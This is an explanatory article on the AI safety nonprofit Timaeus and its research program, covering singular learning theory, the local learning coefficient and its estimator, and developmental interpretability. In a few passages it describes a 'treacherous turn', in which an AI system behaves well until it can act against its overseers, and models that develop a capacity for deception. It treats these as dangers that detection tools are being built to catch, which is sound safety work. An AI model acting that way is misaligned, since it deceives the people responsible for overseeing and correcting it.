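# Timaeus and the institutional bet on developmental interpretability

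## How Timaeus began and what it set out to do

Timaeus was a nonprofit AI safety research organization. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched it in October 2023 to pursue a research program proposed by Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. In 2026 it merged into a larger organization, now named Resolution. Timaeus focused on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems more intelligent than people. It started from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of statistical learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators over about two decades. SLT covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. The founders wanted to use the theory to follow how structure forms inside a network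 during training, a line of study they called developmental interpretability.

### Training and the loss landscape

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its errors as a single number called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network can complete sentences or play chess, though nobody has written down the procedure it uses. The usual training method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each batch is drawn at random.

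The loss of a network with only two weights can be pictured as a terrain, where each point on the map is one setting of the weights and the altitude is the loss. Training is a walk downhill. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and their loss landscapes have as many dimensions. The low ground is rarely a single pit. Hoogland's early primer for alignment researchers, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, describes valleys with rivers at the bottom, along which the weights can change while the loss stays at its minimum.

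Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, and for circuits, which are groups of weights that together perform a recognizable computation. The July 2023 post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which outlined the program Timaeus later took up, proposed studying these structures as they form during training. It took developmental biology as its model. An adult animal's organs are hard to study separately because they are so interconnected, but a biologist who follows the embryo sees them appear one after another, when fewer other organs are present. The order also helps show how each organ depends on the rest. If a network also develops in steps, researchers could study each step separately and combine the results to explain the finished network.

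The analogy assumes that networks develop in distinguishable steps and that these steps recur from one network to the next, as organs recur from mouse to mouse. In 2023, nobody had established either assumption for large neural networks, and the post offered the first as a working hypothesis. The broader idea of studying a network through its training was not new. A footnote credits Naomi Saphra, a machine learning researcher, with much the same proposal, to which the post added a mathematical theory of what a step is.

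### What makes a model singular

Murfet explained the term in an interview with Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Singular models break two conditions that many standard theorems of statistics rely on: different parameter settings always give different models, and even the smallest change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. A straight-line fit meets both conditions, since changing the slope gives a different line.

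A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, multiplies its input first by *a* and then by *b*. If the right answer is always six times the input, then *a* = 2 with *b* = 3 is perfect, as is *a* = 1 with *b* = 6 or any other pair on the curve *ab* = 6. A mathematician can remove the redundancy in a smooth curve like this one by relabeling the parameters. If the right answer is instead always zero, the perfect settings are all those with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. At the crossing, either weight can change without causing errors, but not both at once. No relabeling can smooth out this point, which geometers call a singularity, and the bell-curve approximations of classical statistics fail there.

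The weights' freedom, or degeneracy, interests Murfet because it varies across the loss landscape. He gives the example of a model with ten weights. At its most accurate solution, the loss depends on all ten. At a somewhat less accurate one, it depends on only eight, and the other two can change without affecting it. The eight-weight solution is more degenerate, and SLT counts it as simpler. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this simplicity, and most of Timaeus's later measurements are estimates of the LLC.

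### Two kinds of phase transition

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than settling on one, and revises these probabilities as data come in. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. In a classical model the posterior narrows steadily around the best setting, but in a singular model it can jump.

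In the ten-weight model, for example, when there are few samples, the posterior puts most of its probability near the eight-weight solution, because a larger volume of weight settings there fits the data about equally well. Each further sample makes that solution's small inaccuracy matter more. Past some critical number of samples, most of the probability moves to the neighborhood of the more accurate solution. Such a sudden shift from one region of weights to another as the number of samples grows is called a Bayesian phase transition.

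A dynamical phase transition happens in an actual training run. In the discussion under Timaeus's launch announcement, Murfet defined it as SGD staying for a time under the strong influence of one critical point of the loss (a place where the landscape is level) and then coming under the influence of another. The two-weight toy network does this if the right answer is six times the input and both weights start very close to zero. The slope along each weight is proportional to the size of the other weight, so the landscape is almost flat at first and the loss hardly moves for a long stretch. The weights slowly grow, and the growth of each steepens the slope for the other. The loss then falls fast until the pair reaches the curve *ab* = 6, where the landscape is level again.

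No general theorem links a jump in the posterior to a drop in the loss during training. SGD follows a single setting of the weights, while the posterior is a distribution over all of them, and *Towards Developmental Interpretability* concedes that physicists have no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle. The post still conjectures that most of the abrupt changes reported in training are phase transitions in the SLT sense, because the same landscape shapes both processes. Murfet suggested a way to check individual cases. He argued that, given enough samples, a dynamical transition corresponds to a Bayesian one if the LLC is higher at the later critical point than at the earlier one, which researchers can test by estimating both values. By October 2023 he and his colleagues had done this in one toy model.

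This gap between theory and practice existed from the start, and the people involved knew it. In his primer, Hoogland went through a dozen or so objections to SLT, dismissed several, and named the unclear relation between Bayesian inference and SGD as his biggest source of doubt. The program tests whether predictions about the posterior hold in networks that engineers train by other means, so every success has to come from experiment.

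### From an unanswered email to an organization

Murfet came to SLT before he cared about alignment. He had worked in algebraic geometry for years when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on how performance improves with scale convinced him that deep learning had serious scientific content. He then opened Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, thought its central claim could not be true, and put the book away, but later came back to it. Hardly anyone else outside Japan was reading it.

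Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, wrote to ask Murfet what SLT could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first email. When he did consider the question, he saw no connection, because the alignment research he could follow as a mathematician seemed far from statistics. He told Filan that two things changed his mind. He read more about the alignment problem and came to take it seriously. He also came to expect machines that would do mathematics for a few cents of electricity, which weakened his reasons for slow work in pure mathematics. By mid-2023 he had sketched how the phases of SLT might explain, by analogy with developmental biology, how structure arises in networks. According to the team's funding proposal on Manifund, a website for donating to individual projects, developmental interpretability grew out of this sketch, the "SLT for Alignment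 Plan". The proposal also credits Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first bringing SLT to the attention of alignment researchers, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

The two communities met at a summit from 19 June to 1 July 2023, with a week of introductory lectures online and a week of research talks in person in Berkeley. The announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, promised a path to new interpretability tools, above all for detecting phase transitions during training. According to the proposal on Manifund, about 140 people took part online and 40 in person. One of the speakers, the mathematician Shaowei Lin, wrote in Lin (2023), *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, that understanding the knowledge inside a system and how it gets there would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress would probably need breakthroughs of that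 kind.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* followed in July to mark the end of the summit, and laid out a plan for six months of tests. Planning for an organization had begun in June, and on 22 October Timaeus announced itself, with a first grant of $142,000 from donors on Manifund. Hoogland, who had a master's degree in theoretical physics from Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology startup, became executive director. Van Wingerden, also an Amsterdam physicist and formerly chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel took on strategy and outreach. The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and David "Davidad" Dalrymple were advisers. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland in a training program for alignment researchers and was also one of the lead donors. The name comes from the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements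 to the regular solids, a theory the founders called wrong, though they liked the faith in mathematics behind it.

Murfet's formal position is less clear than his part in the ideas. The LessWrong version of the announcement credits him with establishing the agenda but leaves him out of the core team, while the version Timaeus posted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists him first in that team, as research director. He kept his university post for the time being. In late 2024 Hoogland told Filan, in *38.2 - Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus concentrated on experiments and on scaling the tools to the largest models as fast as it could.

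### The original goal

Timaeus set out to catch dangerous changes in a network during training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* divides the modest version of this goal into three tasks: detect when the network's structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the structures already there. Ideally, engineers would then step in to prevent a misaligned value or a capacity for deception from forming, or stop the training run. The launch announcement also mentions evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviors from developing. Hoogland later gave Filan an even harder example, a tool that could detect whether a model is planning a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can act against the people in charge of it.

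A detector of transitions would not reach that goal alone. It could show that something in the network had reorganized at a certain point in training, and perhaps where, but not whether the resulting circuit is used for arithmetic or deception. The July post allows for this limit in the modest version of its proposal, where developmental interpretability gives evaluators and mechanistic interpretability researchers a signal of when and where to look.

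The post also lists four ways the program could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most important structure building up gradually. They might be too frequent to sort through, or so large that each one involves most of the network and researchers have to reinterpret the whole network each time. Or the structures might form in clean transitions but be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the final model.

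Four months after its launch, Timaeus had two main doubts. The first was whether SLT is useful for real networks. The mathematics was sound, but it was unclear whether anyone could estimate its central quantities at sufficient scale, and whether its predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions, how common such transitions are, and whether researchers can detect them. The team, by then six people, reported that its first experiments had "significantly reduced these uncertainties".

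The team also changed its vocabulary. In July 2023, part of the case for phase transitions was that they are easy to find, because measurable quantities change sharply during them. The experiments found changes that the team called hidden and that were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps, so it began to speak of "developmental stages". This made the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a gradual change can count as a stage, but the evidence for such a stage depends much more on the LLC and on how well researchers can estimate it. Murfet was also more guarded than the report, telling Filan in May 2024 that it remained unclear whether the prediction about phases and transitions is relevant to very large models.

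### Timeline

- June to July 2023: SLT and alignment researchers meet online and in Berkeley.
- July 2023: *Towards Developmental Interpretability* sets out the program.
- 18 to 21 September 2023: The University of Amsterdam hosts an informal workshop, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023).
- 22 October 2023: Timaeus announces its launch.
- 5 to 12 November 2023: The conference for which van Wingerden (2023), in *Apply now for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference*, had invited applications takes place at Wytham Abbey, Oxford.
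- 28 February 2024: Timaeus publishes its first progress report.
- February 2025: The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and through the data the internal structure of the model.
- 10 June 2026: Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, in *Sequent*, announce a nonprofit that unites Timaeus with researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute. The founding team that Resolution lists includes Murfet, who had by then left his tenured post, along with Hoogland and van Wingerden, but not Gietelink Oldenziel.
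- Late June 2026: Sequent becomes Resolution, because, as Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, explains, a startup in formal verification already had the name.
- August 2026: Hoogland (2026) closes the books on an old Timaeus grant and notes that the organization has merged into Resolution.

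## The learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is an exponent. It measures how fast the region of good weights around a solution shrinks as the tolerance for error gets smaller. Let w* be a setting of the weights at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, with a small ball of other settings around it. For a tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of all the settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. When ε is small, this volume follows the law

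V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number (the multiplicity) and λ is the learning coefficient. If m = 1, the logarithmic factor drops out and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

Watanabe derived the law for a model's whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighborhood of a single solution, so two solutions of the same network can have different local learning coefficients (LLCs). Watanabe's global coefficient is the smallest LLC among the best solutions.

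### Models with one or two weights

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays below ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval from 0.2 to 0.02 for w², but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 for w⁴. A lower λ therefore means that a wider range of weights keeps the loss below ε when ε is small.

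The coefficient also measures information. When ε is already small, halving it divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the solution to the new precision takes about λ more bits.

In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl in every direction. With suitable axes, it is the sum of aᵢwᵢ² over all d weights, with every aᵢ positive. The settings within the tolerance ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along the i-th axis is √(ε/aᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of the d half-widths, and therefore to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The steepness of the bowl changes the constant c but not the exponent.

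In *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, Watanabe (2022) gives two rules that cover many other cases. When the loss is a sum of functions of separate weights, their learning coefficients add up. When it is a product of such functions, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. In a sum, each quadratic direction therefore contributes 1/2, each quartic direction 1/4, and a weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing.

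These rules apply to the toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct output is six times the input, the loss near *a* = 2, *b* = 3 rises quadratically across the curve *ab* = 6 and is flat along it, so λ = 1/2 even though there are two weights. If the correct output is zero, the loss is proportional to *a*²*b*². At the origin, where the two lines of perfect settings cross, the product rule again gives 1/2, but both factors reach this minimum, so the multiplicity is 2. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with *a*²*b*² < ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), and the logarithm that comes with the higher multiplicity reflects the extra area near the crossing.

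### Why parameter counts and curvature fail

For regular models, d/2 is a valid measure of complexity. But it has the same value for every solution of a given network, and that value is too high wherever some directions are degenerate.

Curvature varies between solutions. It is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues give the steepness of the bowl along its main axes. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the volume in a regular model is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues. A single flat or quartic direction makes an eigenvalue zero, so the determinant is also zero and the formula divides by zero.

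Other summaries of the Hessian still have finite values at such a point, but they miss part of the geometry. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, note that the trace and the largest eigenvalue measure curvature and ignore the degenerate directions. The rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, reveals how many directions are degenerate but not whether each one is quartic or completely unused. Some losses with two weights show the problem:

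| Loss near the minimum | λ | Eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | two positive |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | one positive, one zero |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 1/2 | one positive, one zero |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | both zero |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 1/4 | both zero |

The losses w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁² have identical Hessians at the origin but different learning coefficients. The same is true of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁² · w₂⁴. Picturing a low LLC simply as a broad valley is also misleading, because the bowl 100w² is ten times narrower than w² at every loss tolerance, yet λ is 1/2 for both.

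When a loss is not a simple sum or product, finding λ exactly requires algebraic geometry. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees new coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of powers. Suppose the loss behaves like u^(2k) in one of these coordinates, while the change of coordinates scales volumes by u^h. The loss is then below ε when u is below ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating u^h up to that point gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The learning coefficient is the smallest value of (h+1)/(2k) over all the new coordinates, so it is always rational. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) works through a neural network with three weights and the loss (*ab* + *c*)² + *a*²*b*⁴. One of the new coordinates enters the loss as a fourth power and the volume as a square, so λ is 3/4, rather than the 3/2 that a parameter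 count would give.

Reparameterizing the weights smoothly and reversibly does not change the LLC. It changes the volume V(ε), but near the solution only by a bounded factor, which leaves the exponent the same. The data do affect the LLC, because they determine the loss. Researchers can also compute the LLC for only some of the weights, or for a different dataset, which gives the refined LLC. Hoogland told Filan that the LLC can be seen as an effective dimensionality, although it is a richer measure than that.

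A network with a low LLC can still compute a complicated function. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight, w, between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the model computes the simple function, the squared error grows quadratically, and λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it computes the lookup table, the error grows like w¹⁶, and λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is the simpler solution by this measure for this model. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because the weights of a real network seem more like source code than like a dial between two functions. They think the LLC may track a more universal kind of complexity in neural networks, but they leave that to future work.

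### The free energy formula

The coefficient matters in Bayesian learning because it helps determine where the posterior concentrates. The posterior probability of a region of weights is proportional to the integral

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

over that region. Here n is the number of samples, L(w) is the average loss on them, and φ(w) is the prior, the probability density that the learner gave each setting before seeing any data. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, with the natural logarithm, so a lower free energy means a higher posterior probability.

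The volume law gives a rough value for Z. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential is tiny there. What remains is roughly the set of settings with an excess loss below 1/n, whose volume is about (1/n)^λ. Z is therefore about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now the loss at the solution, and the free energy is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's exact statement adds a term −(m − 1) log log n and a random remainder that does not grow with n. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have used since 1978 to choose between models.

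Consider a network with two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 40. Their free energies are 0.10n + 5 log n and 0.05n + 40 log n. With 1,000 samples, A comes to about 135 and B to about 326, so nearly all the posterior probability is near A, even though its loss is twice as high. With 10,000 samples, A comes to about 1,046 and B to about 868. Most of the posterior probability moves to B once 0.05n exceeds 35 log n, at about n = 6,100.

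This switch is a Bayesian phase transition, and it is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Counting only the leading terms, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favor of A at 6,000 samples and about 80 to 1 in favor of B at 6,200. If the smaller terms differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch would move by a little over 200 samples.

Counting parameters would not reveal the transition. A and B belong to the same network, so the BIC penalty of (d/2) log n is the same for both, and B scores better at every n.

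The coefficient also affects how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. Watanabe shows that the learner's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss the model can reach by about λ/n, where n is the number of training samples. With 10,000 samples, the difference is about 0.0005 for a λ of 5 and 0.004 for a λ of 40. All these results concern Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent.

### The estimator, step by step

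Nobody can carry out Hironaka's procedure for a typical network with millions of weights. Even for small models, λ usually can't be calculated directly, because it depends on the unknown true distribution of the data. In his 2012 paper, Watanabe showed that λ can instead be estimated from an average of the loss.

The average is taken over a softened version of the posterior, in which exp(−nβL) replaces exp(−nL). The inverse temperature β lies between 0 and 1, and lower values spread the distribution more widely. By the volume law, the amount of weight space with an excess loss of exactly t is proportional to t^(λ−1), ignoring the logarithm. The softened posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβt), so the average of t is λ/(nβ). For the single weight with loss w², where λ = 1/2, the average excess is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying the average excess by nβ gives λ.

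Watanabe set β = 1/log n. The average total excess over n samples is then λ log n, which equals the complexity term in the free energy, so one average at one temperature gives the free energy to leading order. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) contrasts this with thermodynamic integration, an older method that needs averages at many temperatures.

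Lau and colleagues turned the result into a local estimator for large networks. It works as follows.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and compute the loss there, L(w*).
2. Add a term that keeps the samples near w*. In theory the average covers only a small ball, but a hard boundary makes sampling difficult. Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian prior centered on w* instead, which acts like a spring of strength γ.
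3. Run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step uses a random batch of data and changes the weights by (η/2) · [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the batch and η is the step size. The gradient pulls the weights downhill, the spring pulls them back toward w*, and the noise makes them wander.
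4. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract L(w*) to get the average excess loss.
6. Multiply by nβ, with β = 1/log n.

The complete formula is

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

With n = 10,000, log n is about 9.21 and the multiplier, n / log n, is about 1,086. An average excess loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22, the same as 43 or 44 quadratic directions would give, regardless of how many weights the network has. If the loss hardly rises when the weights change slightly, the estimate is low and the solution counts as simple.

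Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses from the gradient calculation in step 4, so they don't need a separate pass over the full dataset for every sample.

### Choosing the settings

Researchers must make several choices when they use the formula. In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples do not spread far enough in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make it diverge. To check the step size, they calculate how often a related sampler, which corrects its numerical errors by rejecting bad steps, would accept the proposed moves. They recommend a step size that gives an average acceptance rate between 0.90 and 0.95.

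The spring strength γ also involves a trade-off. A weak spring lets the samples drift into a neighboring valley. If the loss there is lower than at w*, the average excess loss and therefore the estimate can be negative, although the true LLC is always positive. A very strong spring outweighs the gradient, so the samples reflect the shape of the Gaussian more than that of the loss landscape. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the aim as a region large enough to capture the volume of the minimum but not so large that it includes nearby minima. Lau and colleagues suggest values of γ between 1 and 10 when chains escape or diverge.

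Lau and colleagues recommend sampling until the loss stops rising, since even a slow rise can indicate a serious underestimate. For deep linear networks (several layers but no nonlinear operations), they ran 10,000 steps for the smallest models and 50,000 for the larger ones, and discarded the first 90 percent of each run. They used step sizes ranging from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks with about a thousand weights to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with about 100 million.

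Hoogland and colleagues used quite different settings for a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. At each saved checkpoint they ran 20 independent chains of only 200 steps, with batches of 100 text samples. The measurements over the whole training run took about 200 hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. They reused the same random seed at every checkpoint so that each estimate had the same noise. This smoothed the curve of the LLC over time without changing its overall shape.

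Hoogland and colleagues also changed the temperature. The standard multiplier, n/log n, grows with the dataset. With a million samples it is about 72,000, so a λ of 22 corresponds to an average excess loss of only 0.0003. The gradient term in the SGLD update grows by the same factor, which forces smaller steps, larger batches and longer chains. They replaced n with the batch size m, so the multiplier became m/log m, or about 22 for batches of 100. This makes sampling easier, but the samples reach much higher losses, so the estimate reflects the landscape at a coarser scale, whereas λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero.

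Researchers have since changed the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling algorithms and favored a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradients. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses such an adaptive sampler, still with a Gaussian centered on w*, and applies the estimator to reinforcement learning, with regret in place of the usual loss.

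### What the estimate assumes

The theory requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, which is the average loss over the true distribution rather than over the training data. It also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, and halfway through a run the weights are typically not at a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless apply the formula throughout training. They get stable values if the spring is strong enough, and call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem. Away from a minimum, the estimate still comes from a defined procedure, but the volume law can no longer be used to interpret it.

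Watanabe's proofs assume independent samples, a loss that is a negative log-likelihood, and relatively finite variance, a technical property that limits how much the loss on individual samples can fluctuate near the best solutions. This property holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether the assumption is reasonable for real data. Language models also train on overlapping stretches of text, which are not independent. Hoogland and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss in a small regression model and found that the estimates came in the same order, and that their values were close except at the final checkpoint.

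Another gap comes from the Gaussian localizing term. Watanabe proved his result for a bounded parameter space, and under his conditions the estimator with a hard boundary is asymptotically unbiased, so its average error vanishes as n grows. Lau and colleagues can show that with the Gaussian in place of the boundary, the average still matches a free energy with some coefficient, but it is a conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of γ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc and estimates the local volume itself. This takes only a few samples and also works far from a minimum, but the volume, unlike the LLC, changes when the weights are reparameterized.

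Finally, the estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the samples. Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows as the weights move away from a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that even deep linear networks exceed this limit, because the loss of an N-layer network is a polynomial of degree 2N. The case for using SGLD on such losses therefore depends on tests against known values of λ, which exist for only a few kinds of model. When the true value is unknown, as for an image classifier they studied, Lau and colleagues compare estimates between similar models and keep the sampler settings fixed.

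## The case for building an organization on singular learning theory

Watanabe did not develop singular learning theory (SLT) with alignment in mind, and a good measure of a network's complexity does not make the network safer. People who wanted to build a safety organization on SLT therefore had to explain how the theory would help. They gave separate arguments about how networks learn, how engineers align them and how research gets done, so if one argument fails, the others can still hold.

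### Watching for transitions

A trained language model contains more structure than anyone can examine piece by piece. If the important parts form in a limited number of transitions, researchers can examine the network at those points and look for what has just formed. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists examples that other groups had reported, including how AlphaZero acquires chess concepts and how induction heads form in language models. Induction heads are components that continue a passage by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pattern.

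Hoogland repeated the argument in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, with a diagram of a zebrafish embryo whose cells branch into increasingly specialized types. He said there are logarithmically fewer transitions than end states. This is true of a single line of descent. If every fork splits one type into two, an evenly branching tree with 1,024 final types has 1,023 forks, but each type lies only ten forks from the root. Studying transitions therefore saves a lot of work in explaining one structure but little in explaining the whole network, unless many structures form in the same transition.

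The July 2023 post also describes a more ambitious goal, drawn from logic. The Curry-Howard correspondence identifies a program in a certain simple language with the record of how it was built from basic parts using a fixed set of rules. The history of a network's transitions might be a similar record, giving the form of the network's "program". The content would be the less universal, more perceptual knowledge the network has picked up.

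John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented under the post that it understated the case. He argued that a network changes slowly and continuously within a phase, so observers can see where its behavior is heading and have plenty of time to react. At a transition, the network changes suddenly and extrapolation fails, so transitions are what safety researchers most need to detect.

The two versions depend on different facts. In its launch announcement, Timaeus called developmental interpretability a good investment in a world where many of the important structures form in phase transitions, and made it a top priority to find out whether we live in such a world. Wentworth's version would still hold if most structure formed gradually, provided that the dangerous changes were sudden and observers could follow the gradual ones.

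The timing of a detector's signal also matters. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions and that, in the team's limited experience, the learning coefficient reacts earlier. He did not know whether it reacts early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form, but he guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the new structure. That would be enough for interpretability. It might also be enough for safety during training if the model has no chance to do harm in the meantime, since engineers can go back to an earlier checkpoint.

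By February 2024, Timaeus (2024) expected only that "enough important structure" forms in discrete stages, some of them slow. A slow change leaves time to extrapolate, which removes part of Wentworth's reason for concern. But someone who watched only the loss would have missed the hidden stages even if they were slow. The case for tracking the local learning coefficient (LLC) therefore came to depend less on how fast changes happen and more on detecting changes that other measurements miss.

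Finally, the transitions have to be small enough to study one at a time. To support this, the July 2023 post cites experiments in which networks performed excellently even though training could move their weights only within a very low-dimensional subspace. This evidence is indirect because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight in the network.

### From training data to learned algorithms

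The second argument does not need sudden transitions. It starts from how developers align models today. In his 2025 talk, Hoogland pointed out that each alignment technique in use is an existing deep learning technique with different data:

| Training method | Data that build capabilities | Data that shape values |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | Text from the internet (pre-training) | Demonstrations of good and bad answers (instruction and safety fine-tuning) |
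| Reinforcement learning | Verdicts of an automatic checker on mathematics and code (reasoning training) | Human preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) |
| Training on data the model has revised itself | Mathematics and coding problems | Written moral principles (constitutional AI) |

If developers influence a model's values mainly by choosing its training data, they need to know how a given choice affects the model. *You Are What You Eat*, the 2025 position paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, breaks this question into links between four kinds of structure: the statistical patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss landscape, the course of the learning process, and the algorithms inside the finished model. The team calls these links the S4 correspondence.

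The data and the architecture determine the loss landscape, because the loss is an average over the data. The landscape and the optimizer determine the path that training takes. For a Bayesian learner, the free energy formula describes this step as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. The path leads to particular weights, which encode an algorithm, and the algorithm determines how the model behaves on unseen inputs.

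Hoogland illustrated the connection between algorithms and geometry with a "dead" neuron. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for all the data, the weights that carry its output onward can take any value without changing the loss. Parts of the network that the algorithm does not use therefore create flat directions in the loss landscape, which lower the LLC.

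In a review of the previous year's work, Timaeus (2025) explained that it wanted to follow these links in both directions. "Reading" means inferring a model's algorithms from the geometry around its weights. "Writing", which the team also calls patterning, means working backward from the structure developers want to the data that would produce it. Hoogland compared writing to materials science, where physicists can sometimes start from the optical or magnetic properties they want and derive a recipe for a material that has them.

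The theory already provides a formula for estimating how small changes to the data affect a model. Suppose a developer slightly raises the share of computer code in the training mix. The susceptibility is the derivative of some average property of the model, such as its loss on a task, with respect to that share. Multiplying the susceptibility by the size of the change gives a first estimate of the effect. Large changes would require further terms, and Hoogland hoped, by analogy with physics, that one or two would usually be enough.

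Inferring a model's algorithms from the geometry of its loss landscape works only if different algorithms have different geometry. Hoogland calls the assumption that the landscape reflects a model's algorithms "structural Bayesianism" and presents it as a hypothesis. If a deceptive model and an honest one had the same local geometry, measuring the landscape could not tell them apart.

Writing requires that data matter more than the architecture and the optimizer. Hoogland defended this by observing that one architecture trained on different datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model's own actions produce part of the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and his co-authors accept that any adequate theory must cover this case and therefore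 go beyond the usual assumption of independent samples.

### Why a simpler solution can beat the intended one

The position paper also uses SLT to argue that good training data may not be enough. Even if developers specify the behavior they want perfectly, so that the aligned solution has a lower loss than any other, a model might still learn something else. Human values involve contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, and a model needs a good deal of complexity to represent them. A rule of thumb that gives the right answer on most training examples can be much simpler. In his August 2026 report on an old Timaeus grant, Hoogland called this problem the "Occam gap".

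The calculation is the same as for any two competing solutions. Let u be the shortcut, with loss L(u) and learning coefficient λ(u), and let v be the intended solution, which has a lower loss and a higher coefficient. If the smaller terms in the two free energies cancel, the posterior favors the shortcut as long as

n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (L(u) − L(v))

where n is the number of samples. In the earlier example with solutions A and B, the coefficients differed by 35 and the losses by 0.05. The right-hand side was therefore 700, and the posterior switched at about 6,100 samples.

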